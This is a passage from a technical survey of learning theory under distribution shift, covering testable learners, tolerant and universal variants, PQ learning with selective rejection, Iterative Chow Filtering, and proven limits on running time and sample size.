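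The test error of h is then at most λ plus its training error plus O(ε), or λ + O(ε) with the multiaccurate training of Stavropoulos. Moment matching always outputs the sign of a polynomial, whereas Chow matching can be applied to any hypothesis with low training error. With Chow matching, one organisation could therefore train a classifier and another could test it on its own population.

Chow matching also rejects the test inputs on [0.8, 1], because the threshold at 0.5 outputs +1 on half of the training inputs and on all of the test inputs, so even its average output changes from 0 to 1. Rejection is unnecessary in the realizable setting, where the rule above 0.8 is known to stay the same. In the agnostic setting, any learner that guarantees an error of at most λ + ε for a small ε has to reject here. If the test labels are all +1, λ is 0, and a learner that accepts must output +1 on almost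 all test inputs. If they are all −1, the threshold at 1 is right on every test input and wrong on half of the training inputs, so λ is 0.5. The same predictions then have an error close to 1, about twice the guaranteed bound. The learner can't distinguish the two cases without test labels, so accepting would violate the guarantee in one of them.

### Halfspaces far from the origin

When halfspaces can have any offset τ, each of these methods has a serious weakness even with clean labels. Chow matching and moment matching need polynomials whose degree grows like 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The disagreement region can be so large that the learner rejects data that has not shifted. In the earlier example with τ = √d, the learner can hardly determine the direction of w from training data, and any input of length √d or more lies on the +1 side of some halfspaces with this offset and on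 the −1 side of others. Almost half of all Gaussian inputs are that long, and these inputs all fall in the disagreement region.

Klivans and colleagues combined methods to solve the realizable problem with Gaussian training inputs. Their learner first checks how often the rarer label occurs in the training sample.

If it is extremely rare, the learner gives up on finding the direction of w. It compares the low-degree moments of the test inputs with those of the Gaussian and, if they match, gives every input the more common label. This works because matching moments limit how many test inputs can lie far out in *any* direction. For an even degree k, Markov's inequality gives

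Pr_test[w · x ≥ τ] ≤ E_test[(w · x)^k] / τ^k.

Suppose τ = 5. The Gaussian average of (w · x)⁴ is 3 for every direction w. So if the test inputs match the Gaussian moments up to degree 4, at most about 3/625 of them, or 0.5%, can lie on the rare side. The learner doesn't need to know w or the shape of the test distribution. Matching the moments up to degree 8 reduces the bound to 105/5⁸, or about 0.03%.

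If both labels occur often enough, the learner estimates w by averaging y·x over the training examples and rescaling the result to length one. In any direction perpendicular to w, the label is independent of the input, so the products average to zero. Along w, the average is twice the Gaussian density at τ, which is 0.80 for τ = 0 and 0.11 for τ = 2. For τ = 10 it is only about 1.5 × 10⁻²², which is why the learner needs a different method when one label is rare. The learner then chooses the offset that fits the training labels best. These estimates of w and τ are precise enough to make the disagreement region small, and the learner accepts if few test inputs lie in that region.

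The two cases can be combined because the required degree is low. Once τ is at least 2√k, Markov's inequality bounds the fraction of test inputs on the rare side by 2^(−k), so a degree of order log(1/ε) suffices. The number of moments determines the running time, which is d^O(log 1/ε). With polynomial approximation, the exponent grows with the square of 1/ε instead of its logarithm.

### Intersections of halfspaces and other convex sets

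For intersections of k halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found another way to locate a trained classifier's possible mistakes. They assume Gaussian training inputs and a *balanced* intersection, where each label has probability at least ε. The learner trains an intersection h that rarely disagrees with the true one, f, on Gaussian inputs. It then counts the test inputs near the boundary of h and checks that few test inputs are very far from the origin.

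If h is wrong at a point x that is neither near the boundary of h nor far from the origin, then h gives every point in a ball around x the same label it gives x. A balanced convex set is locally balanced, meaning that a substantial part of any such ball has the same true label as x. So h would be wrong on that part, which has considerable Gaussian probability, and its training error would not be low. All mistakes must therefore lie near the boundary of h or far from the origin, so the two checks cover them whatever the test distribution. Both checks take polynomial time, although training still requires a lot of computation.

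For convex sets that depend on only k directions in the input space, the training phase finds those directions approximately. The tester then lays a grid over the k-dimensional subspace they span and checks that no cell contains an unreasonably large share of the test inputs.

### Neural networks

In 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended TDS learning from classification to regression, in which the learner predicts a number such as a price. They measure the loss of a hypothesis h by the root-mean-square error,

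√(E[(y − h(x))²]),

and define opt and λ with this loss instead of the probability of a mistake. If the learner accepts, its test loss is at most opt + λ + ε.

The concept class consists of neural networks of constant depth, which alternate between weighted sums and an *activation function* that transforms each sum. The activation must be Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input. The S-shaped sigmoid and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, both qualify. In the most general result, each neuron may have a different activation, which the learner isn't given.

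Polynomial approximation is easier in regression than in classification. A classifier jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, so a polynomial, being continuous, must be off by about 1 near the boundary. A Lipschitz network has no jumps, so some polynomial stays within ε of it throughout a ball around the origin. This *uniform approximation* replaces the sandwich. Outside the ball, the polynomial may be far from the network. If the training inputs all lie inside the ball, a test input outside it is proof of a shift. If some training inputs lie outside, the learner matches moments to ensure that test inputs far from the origin contribute little to the loss.

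For bounded inputs, the learner also avoids listing all the monomials. With 100 variables, there are 4.7 × 10¹³ monomials of degree at most 10. The learner instead uses a *kernel*, a function that computes the inner product of two inputs' monomial vectors without writing the vectors out. It draws reference points from both the training and the test inputs, and describes any new input by its kernel values with these points, so 10,000 reference points turn each input into a list of 10,000 numbers. A weighted sum of these numbers can approximate the network that achieves λ, because the reference points come from both distributions.

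The learner then compares two matrices, which hold the average products of pairs of kernel features in training and in testing. The difference between the learned function and the approximation of the best network is a weighted sum of these features, so the matrices determine its average square. If the matrices are close, a small average squared difference in training implies a small one in testing. This is the transfer lemma with kernel features in place of monomials.

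The results rest on three assumptions:

- The training inputs either lie in the unit ball and are *hypercontractive*, or have tails that fall off faster than exponentially in every direction. Hypercontractivity means, roughly, that no low-degree polynomial gets most of its average square from very rare inputs. It ensures that the matrices match when nothing has shifted.
- The relevant parameters of the network, such as the sizes of its weights, have constant bounds.
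- Labels lie between −M and M in both training and testing. A bound on an average power of the labels higher than the second is also enough.

The test inputs may be arbitrary, but the last assumption restricts the test labels. The researchers prove that some such restriction is necessary. With a squared loss, a very rare test input with an enormous label can dominate the error, and a finite sample may not contain that input.

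### Running times

The table gives the best upper bounds for these methods. Here d is the number of input variables, poly(...) means at most a fixed power of the listed quantities, and Õ is like O but also ignores logarithmic factors. The error bounds omit constant factors in front of ε.

| Concept class | Training inputs | Promised test error or loss | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | O(λ) + ε | poly(d, 1/ε) |
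| Halfspaces | Gaussian or hypercube | λ + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian | λ + ε | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²), or d^Õ(k³) for constant ε |
| Degree-2 polynomial thresholds | Gaussian or hypercube | λ + ε | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) |
| Degree-q polynomial thresholds in k dimensions | Gaussian | λ + ε | d^Õ(q⁶k⁵/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | Hypercube | λ + ε | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Hypercube | λ + ε | d^(O(log(s/ε))^O(t)) |
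| Halfspaces, realizable | Gaussian | ε | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Balanced intersections of k halfspaces, realizable | Gaussian | ε | Training: poly(d)·exp(O(k⁵/ε)); testing: poly(d, k, 1/ε) |
| Balanced convex sets in k dimensions, realizable | Gaussian | ε | Training: poly(d)·2^poly(k/ε); testing: poly(d)·(k/ε)^O(k) |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, hypercontractive | opt + λ + ε | poly(d, M, 1/ε) |
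| Single ReLU neuron | Bounded, hypercontractive | opt + λ + ε | poly(d, M)·2^O(1/ε) |

A polynomial threshold is a classifier that outputs the sign of a polynomial, so a halfspace is a polynomial threshold of degree 1. The circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates arranged in t layers. For circuits, switching from L2 to L1 sandwiching made an exponential difference. The earlier method handled only formulas, in which each gate feeds a single other gate, and its exponent contained the square root of s. The current exponent contains only powers of log s.

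*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) gives the most recent improvement for intersections of k halfspaces. For a constant ε such as 0.1, it reduces the required degree under the Gaussian from roughly k⁶ to roughly k³. The argument uses the smoothness of the boundary, measured by how quickly the probability of lying within a distance r of it grows with r. Under the Gaussian, this probability is at most about 0.8r for one halfspace and only of order r√(log k) for an intersection of k halfspaces, whereas adding up the bounds for the individual halfspaces would give 0.8kr.

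The first two rows show how much the constant in front of λ can affect running time. A learner for homogeneous halfspaces runs in polynomial time if its error bound can use a constant multiple of λ. If the bound must use λ itself, the best known method has a running time whose exponent grows like 1/ε². The running time for the noise-free problem is between these two, even with arbitrary offsets.

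When training inputs are bounded, the running times for neural networks match the best known ones for learning without distribution shift, but they rise quickly with network size and depth. For general Lipschitz networks of depth t with k neurons in the first hidden layer, the running time is poly(d, M) · 2^Õ(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε). If the inputs are unbounded but have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, even a sigmoid network with one hidden layer takes time d^poly(k log(M/ε)).

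### Applying the theorems to models in use

These running times are far too long for networks of practical size. With 1,000 neurons in the first hidden layer, depth 2 and ε = 0.1, the general bound includes 2 raised to a power of more than 600,000, even ignoring hidden constants. Running times that are polynomial in d can also be impractical. If the exponent for halfspaces is taken to be exactly 1/ε², a learner given 13 medical measurements (d = 13) and ε = 0.1 would have to compare about 4 × 10¹⁶ moments.

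The required precision is a separate obstacle. In Chow matching, the tolerance for each average is ε/(B·d^(2ℓ)). For 13 measurements (d = 13), degree ℓ = 4, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, this is about 10⁻¹⁰, and estimating an average that precisely takes about 10²⁰ test inputs. The term counts in the proofs are crude, so a looser tolerance may well work on real data. But the theorem would no longer apply, so an acceptance would be only a heuristic signal, and its reliability would have to be measured.

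The theorem for neural networks also doesn't certify a network that has already been trained. Its learner fits a kernel function by least squares, and networks serve only as the benchmark for that function's error. Chow matching is closer to practice because it can test any finished classifier, including a large neural network. The resulting bound on test error is the network's training error plus λ plus ε, where λ is the joint error for a class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials, such as halfspaces or small decision trees. If that class is small decision trees and the task is recognising objects in photographs, λ would be large because no small decision tree performs well, and the bound would be nearly useless however accurate the network is.

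Most of the classification results assume that inputs are Gaussian or independent fair coin flips, partly to rule out training distributions that put many inputs close to a classifier's boundary. The results for neural networks don't need to rule these out, because a Lipschitz function changes little between nearby points. Their weaker assumptions, which include boundedness and hypercontractivity, could plausibly hold for real measurements after rescaling. Boundedness is much easier to check, because hypercontractivity concerns every low-degree polynomial of the inputs.

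## Learners that reject less often

A TDS learner must accept when the training and test marginals are identical, but it may reject whenever they differ. Two real populations never have identical marginals, so the definition allows a learner to reject every real test set. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection to the first TDS algorithms, which can reject a whole test set over a tiny shift. Suppose the training and test inputs are standard Gaussian, except that typing errors have set one measurement to 100 in one of every 1,000 test records. The average square of that measurement is then about 11 instead of 1, so a learner that matches moments rejects the whole test set, even though the faulty records could add at most 0.001 to the test error.

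Three changes to the definition reduce how often a learner rejects. The first requires it to accept every test marginal in a family, the second requires the same for every test marginal close enough to the training marginal, and the third lets it answer on some test inputs and abstain on the others.

### Accepting a family of distributions

A *universal* TDS learner must accept whenever the test marginal belongs to a family fixed in advance. Soundness stays the same, so the error guarantee also covers test sets from outside the family if the learner happens to accept them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues built the first universal learners in 2024. One of them learns balanced intersections of k halfspaces from Gaussian inputs with clean labels. Its family contains every distribution that meets two conditions, for a fixed constant C and every direction v of length one:

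- The average of (v · x)⁴ is at most C.
- The probability density of v · x is at most C everywhere.

The first condition limits how many inputs lie far from the origin, and the second limits how many lie in a thin slab. Suppose a new population is a standard Gaussian whose mean has moved by one standard deviation. The largest average of (v · x)⁴ is then 10 and the density never exceeds 0.4, so the family with C = 10 includes it. The family also includes some heavy-tailed populations and some made up of several separate groups.

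The learner can afford to accept so much because it looks only where its classifier could be wrong. As explained earlier, a trained intersection h with a low enough training error can make mistakes only near its own boundary or far from the origin. The tester therefore takes two measurements on the test inputs:

1. It counts the inputs that lie within a small distance r of the boundary of any of the k halfspaces that form h. The distance from x to one such boundary is |w · x − τ|, so this takes k short calculations per input.
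2. It finds the largest average of (v · x)² over all directions v, which is the largest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix. If this average is at most M, then at most a fraction M/R² of the inputs lie further out than R in any given direction.

Both measurements take polynomial time, and neither requires the test inputs to resemble a Gaussian. The two numbers only have to be small, which they are for any distribution in the family. A slab that extends r to either side of a boundary has probability at most 2Cr, so with C = 10, k = 3 and r = 0.0001, the three slabs together contain at most 0.6% of the inputs.

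Such coarse measurements are enough only if h is extremely accurate, which makes training more demanding. The guarantee also requires very little label noise, with λ at most of order e^(−k/ε). For k = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹³, ignoring hidden factors. A second version of the learner compares moments instead of using the eigenvalue. It tolerates a λ of order (k/ε)^(−k), or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ here, which is still less than one wrong diagnosis in a thousand. However, its test takes longer, and it is no longer guaranteed to accept the broad family.

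The density condition also excludes much real data. Yes-or-no measurements and categories such as type of chest pain take only finitely many values, so they have no density. A universal learner might still accept hospital records with such entries, but the definition does not require it to.

### Accepting small changes

A *tolerant* TDS learner must accept every test marginal close to the training marginal in total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two marginals assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same inputs. It is also the smallest fraction of training inputs that must change to turn the training marginal into the test marginal. In the typing-error example, it is 0.001.

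Goel and colleagues require the learner to accept, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever TV is at most a chosen tolerance θ. For classes with low-degree L2 sandwiching polynomials, their learner guarantees a test error of at most

O(λ) + 2θ + ε

if it accepts. A tolerance of 0.05 thus adds 0.1 to the promised error.

The learner removes outliers rather than estimating the distance itself, because known methods for estimating it on real-valued inputs take time exponential in d. It looks for a low-degree polynomial p whose average square is much larger over the test inputs than over the training inputs, and discards the test inputs where p² exceeds some threshold. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. If it has discarded clearly more than a fraction θ of the test inputs, it rejects the whole test set. Otherwise it accepts. The bound includes a θ term because it counts every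 discarded input as a possible mistake. In the example with the typing errors, the learner would discard roughly the faulty records and accept.

No tolerant learner can avoid a term of this kind. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.9 and are all labeled −1. In the test data, 95% of the inputs come from the same distribution and 5% lie between 0.9 and 1. If the true threshold is at 0.9, those 5% are labeled +1, and if it is at 1, they are labeled −1. In both cases λ is zero and the total variation distance is 0.05, so a learner with tolerance 0.05 must accept. By the two-worlds inequality, its error is at least 0.025 in at least one of the two cases.

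Tolerance helps with a few odd records, but much less with a changed population. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by one standard deviation, the distance is 0.38, so 2θ would be 0.76. Small changes also accumulate over many measurements. If 13 independent measurements each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the distance is 0.12 for each one but 0.41 for all 13 together. Goel and colleagues show that their learner partly makes up for this, because it also accepts any test marginal that makes no set of inputs more than twice as likely as in training, even if the distance is large.

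### Abstaining on single inputs

A learner that judges the test set as a whole discards its good predictions along with the bad ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, had already proposed a finer model, *PQ learning*, named after their symbols P and Q for the training and test distributions. A PQ learner outputs a classifier h and a *selector*, which accepts or rejects each input separately. Two quantities measure its performance:

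- The *selective error* is the probability that a test input is accepted and h mislabels it.
- The *rejection rate* is the probability that the selector rejects a *training* input. It must not exceed a chosen level η.

It may seem odd to count rejections on the training distribution, since the user cares about the test inputs. But no learner can promise to answer on a fixed share of test inputs, because all of them may lie where the training data says nothing about the labels. The training distribution provides a standard that the learner can meet, and it prevents the useless solution of rejecting everything. It also limits rejections in testing indirectly, since

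Pr_test[reject] ≤ Pr_train[reject] + TV.

This limit can be weak. Suppose a group of patients makes up 5% of the training population and 50% of the test population. A selector with η = 0.05 may reject every member of the group, and therefore half of the test inputs. The total variation distance is 0.45, so the inequality allows a test rejection rate of up to 50%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases. Their example is software that guesses gender from photographs, which has been far less accurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. Refusing to answer for one group can also do harm, so they recommend collecting more diverse training data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

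The selective error measures wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, not of the answers given. If the selector accepts only a tenth of the test inputs, a selective error of 0.05 means half of the answers are wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm for the realizable setting, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It finds a classifier h in the class that fits the training data.
2. It searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
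3. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

The true classifier agrees with h on all training examples, so the search would find it if the two disagreed on too many of the remaining test inputs. When the search fails, the accepted inputs that h misclassifies therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the test sample. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so with enough data it rejects few new inputs from the training distribution.

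In the earlier example with a gap between 0.49 and 0.51, half of the test inputs fell into the gap, so the TDS learner rejected the whole test set. When h switches at 0.5, Rejectron rejects one half of the gap in each of two rounds and labels all the other inputs correctly.

These learners need the unlabelled test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 and then given scans of COVID-19 patients. Each scan may look normal on its own, but a dense cluster of similar scans is suspicious if it lies in a region where the training data leaves the label uncertain. A selector built from the training data alone could not detect the cluster.

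The guarantee needs more data than ordinary learning. For a class of VC dimension D and n examples from each distribution, the rejection rate is at most ε* and the selective error at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8D ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For halfspaces on 13 measurements and δ = 0.05, ε* is 0.34 with 10,000 examples from each distribution and 0.04 with a million. Without shift, the error falls roughly in proportion to D/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some PQ problems require the square root of D/n instead.

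*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends this approach to imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions one after another. It generalizes Rejectron to certify whole sequences of actions instead of single predictions.

### Why noisy labels force more rejections or more errors

Rejectron's argument relies on a classifier that is right everywhere. In the agnostic setting, let f* be the classifier that achieves the joint error, and let λ_train and λ_test be its errors on the two distributions, so that λ = λ_train + λ_test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, on some problems, every PQ learner has a selective error or a rejection rate of at least order √λ_train. If λ_train is 0.01, this lower bound is of order 0.1.

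A small example shows where the square root comes from. A region contains 10% of the training inputs and is divided into ten blocks with 1% each. All training labels are −1. The test inputs are uniform over the region, so each block contains 10% of them. In the test data, one block has the label +1 and the other nine have −1, but the learner's data doesn't show which block has the +1. The class contains the ten classifiers that answer +1 on exactly one block, and the one that always answers −1. The classifier that answers +1 on the correct block makes no mistakes on the test data and is wrong on 1% of the training data, so λ = λ_train = 0.01.

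If the learner answers −1 everywhere, it is wrong on 10% of the test inputs. If it rejects the whole region, it makes no mistakes but has a rejection rate of 10%. If it rejects half of each block, its selective error and rejection rate are both 5%. For every learner, the sum of selective error and rejection rate is at least 10% when averaged over the ten possible positions of the odd block, because a small change in the labelling rule is ten times as large on the test distribution as on the training distribution.

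TDS learning avoids this trade-off because the learner may reject the whole test set when the marginals are very different, as they are in the example. It can therefore guarantee an error of at most λ + opt + ε whenever it accepts, and opt is zero here. A PQ learner must answer on most of the region if η is well below 0.1.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

Goel and colleagues used their outlier removal to build PQ learners for several standard classes, the first whose running time is not exponential in the number of input variables. These learners require L2 sandwiching, and their selective error is O(λ/η) + ε, with an unspecified constant. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) improved on both the sandwiching requirement and the error bound.

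Chow matching is the TDS test that compares averages involving the classifier's output. Discarding test inputs until these averages match their training values can require too many rejections, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the classifier h switches from −1 to +1 at 0. Then h outputs +1 on half of the training inputs and on all of the test inputs. To reduce the share of test inputs that are accepted and labelled +1 to a half, the selector would have to reject half of the interval from 0 to 1. That half contains a quarter of the training inputs, which is too many because the rejection rate has to stay small.

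Iterative Chow Filtering replaces the match with an upper limit. For a factor R greater than 1, and for every polynomial p of low degree that is never negative, it aims for

E_test[p(x), where x is accepted and h(x) = +1] ≤ R · E_train[p(x), where h(x) = +1],

apart from a small tolerance, and for the same inequality with h(x) = −1. Inputs that don't meet the stated condition count as zero in these averages. In the example, the test density between 0 and 1 is twice the training density, so with R = 2 the inequality holds for every such polynomial, and the selector needn't reject anything.

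This condition is enough to control the error. The sandwiching polynomials of f* provide a nonnegative polynomial q that is at least 1 wherever f* outputs −1, and whose average over the training inputs is barely larger than the share of them on which f* outputs −1. With p = q, the left-hand side of the inequality is at least the share of test inputs that are accepted and on which h outputs +1 but f* outputs −1. The right-hand side is about R times the share of training inputs with the same disagreement. The same argument covers inputs on which h outputs −1 and f* outputs +1. So h and f* disagree on accepted test inputs at most about R times as often as on training inputs, where they disagree with probability at most λ_train + err_train(h). L1 sandwiching suffices because the argument uses only nonnegative polynomials.

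The algorithm enforces the condition in these steps:

1. It trains h on the labelled data by polynomial regression, which brings the training error close to opt.
2. It discards test inputs on which some polynomial with a small training average takes an enormous value.
3. For each output of h, it searches among the polynomials with a small average size over the training inputs that receive this output. It looks for the one with the largest average over the remaining test inputs. This is a convex optimization problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently for a fixed degree.
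4. If even the largest average is small, it stops. Otherwise it has found a polynomial p that violates the condition, and it chooses the smallest threshold t for which the region |p(x)| > t, on that side of h, contains at least R times as large a share of the test sample as of the training sample, plus a small margin.
5. It discards the test inputs in this region and returns to step 3.

The final selector accepts an input if it lies in none of the discarded regions.

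For example, suppose there is one input variable, the training inputs are standard Gaussian, h outputs +1 above zero and −1 below, and R = 20. In the test data, 90% of the inputs are also standard Gaussian, but 10% are at x = 6. Suppose the search returns x⁴, up to scaling. Its average, counting it as zero where h outputs −1, is 1.5 in training and 131 in testing, which is far more than 20 times as large. The smallest suitable threshold corresponds to x = 2.56. The selector rejects the inputs above it, which include the whole cluster at 6 and make up 10.5% of the test inputs but only 0.5% of the training inputs.

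Whenever there is a violation, a suitable threshold exists. The average of a nonnegative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each t, the probability that the quantity exceeds t. If the test curve stayed below R times the training curve at every t, the test average would stay below R times the training average, and there would be no violation.

The same ratio explains why the selector rejects few training inputs. Each discarded region's training probability is at most 1/R times the share of the test sample that the algorithm discards with it. The algorithm can discard each test input only once, so these shares add up to at most 1. The regions together therefore contain at most about 1/R of the training inputs, even if the algorithm discards the entire test sample. Each round also removes a minimum share of the test sample, so the process ends.

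### The error bound and its price

Setting R = 1/η gives a rejection rate of at most η and a selective error of at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

Suppose λ_train and opt are both 0.01, λ_test is 0.02, and η is 0.1. The bound is then 0.02 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.22, plus ε. For the same distributions, λ is 0.03, so Chow matching gives a TDS guarantee of λ + opt = 0.04, plus ε. Stavropoulos's multiaccurate training lowers this to 0.03, plus ε. Both guarantees apply only if the learner accepts the test set.

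Noisier labels quickly make the bound useless. In the earlier example of a faulty instrument that flips one label in ten at two identical sites, λ_train, λ_test and opt are all 0.1. With η = 0.1, the bound is 2.1. Even for a selector that may reject half of all training inputs, the bound is 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, although there is no shift. A better proof could not remove the division by η, because if the region in the blocks example has probability 2η instead of 0.1, the same calculation gives a selective error of at least λ_train/(4η) for every learner with rejection rate η.

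A user who knew λ_train could balance the two quantities by choosing η near √(λ_train + opt), which is 0.14 for the first set of numbers. The learner can estimate opt but not λ_train, because λ_train depends on f*, which in turn depends on the test labels.

The filter also yields a tolerant TDS learner, which runs it and rejects the whole test set if the selector rejects too many test inputs. For tolerance θ, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove an error bound of

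λ_test + R(λ_train + opt) + θR/(R − 1) + ε,

where the user may choose any R above 1. With R = 2, θ = 0.01 and the first set of numbers, this is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.08, plus ε. It is much lower than the PQ bound of 0.22, because this learner need not answer at all when the populations differ by more than θ.

Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that any efficient TDS learner can be used to build an efficient PQ learner, but the direct method has better error bounds and, for some classes, a much shorter running time. One such class is DNF formulas, which join yes-or-no features into groups with AND and then join the groups with OR. For formulas with s groups, uniform training inputs on the hypercube, and constant error and rejection rate, the exponent of d in the running time falls from roughly √s to order (log s)². The method remains impractical for halfspaces because the sandwiching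 polynomials must be accurate to within order εη instead of ε, so their degree grows like 1/(εη)². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the degree is 10,000 when ε = η = 0.1, compared with 100 for Chow matching. It is not known whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials.

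## Proven limits on running time and sample size

Certified learning can require a lot of data and computing time, and some of this requirement is unavoidable. An information limit is a minimum number of examples that every learner needs, however long it computes. A computational limit is a minimum running time that applies even when data is plentiful. Both limits can arise when λ = 0, where the two-worlds proofs about λ do not rule out a perfect classifier.

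### Test inputs from a hidden set

A classifier of yes-or-no features is *monotone* if changing a feature from −1 to +1 never changes its output from +1 to −1. Many diagnoses are roughly monotone, because an additional symptom rarely makes a disease less likely. In 2024, Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning of monotone functions of d features takes at least 2^(0.04d) training examples or 2^(0.04d) test inputs, even when λ = 0. The bound holds when the training inputs are uniform on the hypercube, ε and δ are at most 0.1, and d is large enough. For d = 1,000, the bound is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

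The proof compares two scenarios that differ in both their test inputs and their labels. With d = 1,000, S is a hidden set of 2¹⁰⁰ random inputs.

- In the unshifted world, the test inputs are uniform on the hypercube and every label is −1.
- In the shifted world, the test inputs come only from S. The label of x is +1 if some member of S has no feature larger than the same feature of x, and −1 otherwise.

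Both rules are monotone, and in each world a single rule labels both the training and test data, so λ = 0. In the unshifted world, the learner must accept and answer −1 on at least 90% of test inputs. In the shifted world, every test input has the label +1, so the learner must reject or answer +1 on at least 90% of them.

A learner with 2⁴⁰ examples of each kind almost certainly can't tell the worlds apart. A random training input lies above a given member of S in all 1,000 features with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴¹⁵. Training inputs and members of S form 2¹⁴⁰ pairs, so the chance that any training label is +1 is at most about 2⁻²⁷⁵. The test inputs look uniform unless the learner draws the same member of S twice, which happens with probability at most 2⁸⁰/2¹⁰⁰, about one in a million. Unlike in the proofs about λ, more data would help, because repeats would start to appear after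 roughly 2⁵⁰ test inputs.

Without shift, the hidden set does no harm, because the rule in the shifted world gives +1 to a negligible share of uniform inputs and a classifier that always answers −1 is almost perfect. Existing algorithms learn monotone functions under the uniform distribution, even with noisy labels, in time of about 2^√d for constant ε, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For d = 10,000, that is about 2¹⁰⁰, while TDS learning needs at least 2^(0.04d) = 2⁴⁰⁰ examples. The difference only matters for large d, since 2^(0.04d) is just 16 when d = 100.

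Klivans and colleagues proved the same lower bound for convex sets with Gaussian training inputs, where learning without shift again takes about 2^√d time. The region labeled +1 can be the convex hull of a hidden set of inputs, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. A fresh Gaussian input almost never falls inside this hull, because it lies about √d from the origin, while the furthest of 2^(0.1d) hidden inputs reaches only about 0.37√d in the same direction.

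### Sample size and Rademacher complexity

In November 2026, Stavropoulos gave bounds on the sample size for general classes, under the definition of TDS learning that requires a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε. They depend on the *Rademacher complexity* of the class,

R_m = E[ max over f in the class of |(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_m f(x_m)) / m| ],

where x₁, …, x_m are random training inputs and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. R_m is 1 if the class can fit every labelling of the sample, and close to 0 if no member fits random labels much better than chance.

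For the class of two constant classifiers, R_m is about 0.8/√m, or 0.008 for m = 10,000. For monotone functions of 1,000 features, R_m is still close to 1 at m = 2⁴⁰⁰. Two inputs are comparable if one is at least as large as the other in every feature, and monotone functions can label a set of inputs in any way if no two of them are comparable. Two random inputs are comparable with probability about 2⁻⁴¹⁴, so almost every input in a sample of 2⁴⁰⁰ is comparable to no other.

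Let m* be the sample size at which R_m falls to about ε. Stavropoulos proved that, up to constant factors, m* times a fixed power of 1/ε samples are enough for TDS learning, and √m* samples are necessary. The lower bound assumes that the class is closed under complement and contains the constant classifier +1. Adding the reversals of all monotone functions satisfies this condition, and the lower bound for d = 1,000 is then at least about 2²⁰⁰ samples. This is much larger than 2⁴⁰, but the learner must also meet a stronger guarantee.

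Rademacher complexity arises in a related testing problem. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) studied testers that check whether any classifier in a fixed class can distinguish an unknown distribution from a known one. The tester must accept if the distributions are equal, and reject if some classifier's average output differs between them by more than ε. In their medical example, the classifiers are small decision trees, and the tester checks whether a simply described group is overrepresented among patients with a disease.

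A TDS learner can do this job when given training inputs from the known distribution, all labelled +1, and test inputs from the unknown one. If it accepts, its hypothesis h has a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε. The constant classifier +1 has no training error, so h must output +1 on all but a fraction ε of the test inputs. Therefore, any f in the class outputs −1 at most 2ε more often in testing than in training. The same is true of −f, so f outputs each label with about the same frequency on both distributions.

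The lower bound on sample size applies even though the training labels in this argument are very simple, because the guarantee must cover every possible labelling of the test inputs. If λ = 0 is known in advance, the learner needs only a weaker guarantee and may need less data.

Conversely, a tester and an agnostic learner together give a TDS learner. The agnostic learner helps to train a hypothesis h with a small multiaccuracy error, and the tester must then show that the average of h(x)f(x) is nearly the same in training and testing for every f. Since the tester compares only averages of f(x), Stavropoulos adapts a method of Bun and colleagues that edits the test sample. If h is an ordinary classifier, the method discards every input on which h outputs -1 and keeps each of the others with probability 1/2. It replaces all the discarded inputs with training inputs, chosen so that the edited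 sample still follows the training marginal if there is no shift. Any difference the tester then finds comes from the inputs on which h outputs +1 or from a change in how common those inputs are. The learner checks for a change in how common they are separately.

The √m lower bound for testing again uses a hidden set. The proof draws m inputs from the known distribution and splits them at random into two halves. If R_m is large, some f in the class has clearly different averages on the two halves, so at least one half differs noticeably from the known distribution. A tester that draws far fewer than √m inputs from that half will almost never draw the same input twice, and without repeats its sample looks like fresh draws from the known distribution. For the upper bound, the tester uses its sample to estimate the Rademacher complexity of the class under the unknown distribution. If the estimate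 is too high, the tester rejects. Otherwise, the sample averages are accurate for all classifiers in the class at once.

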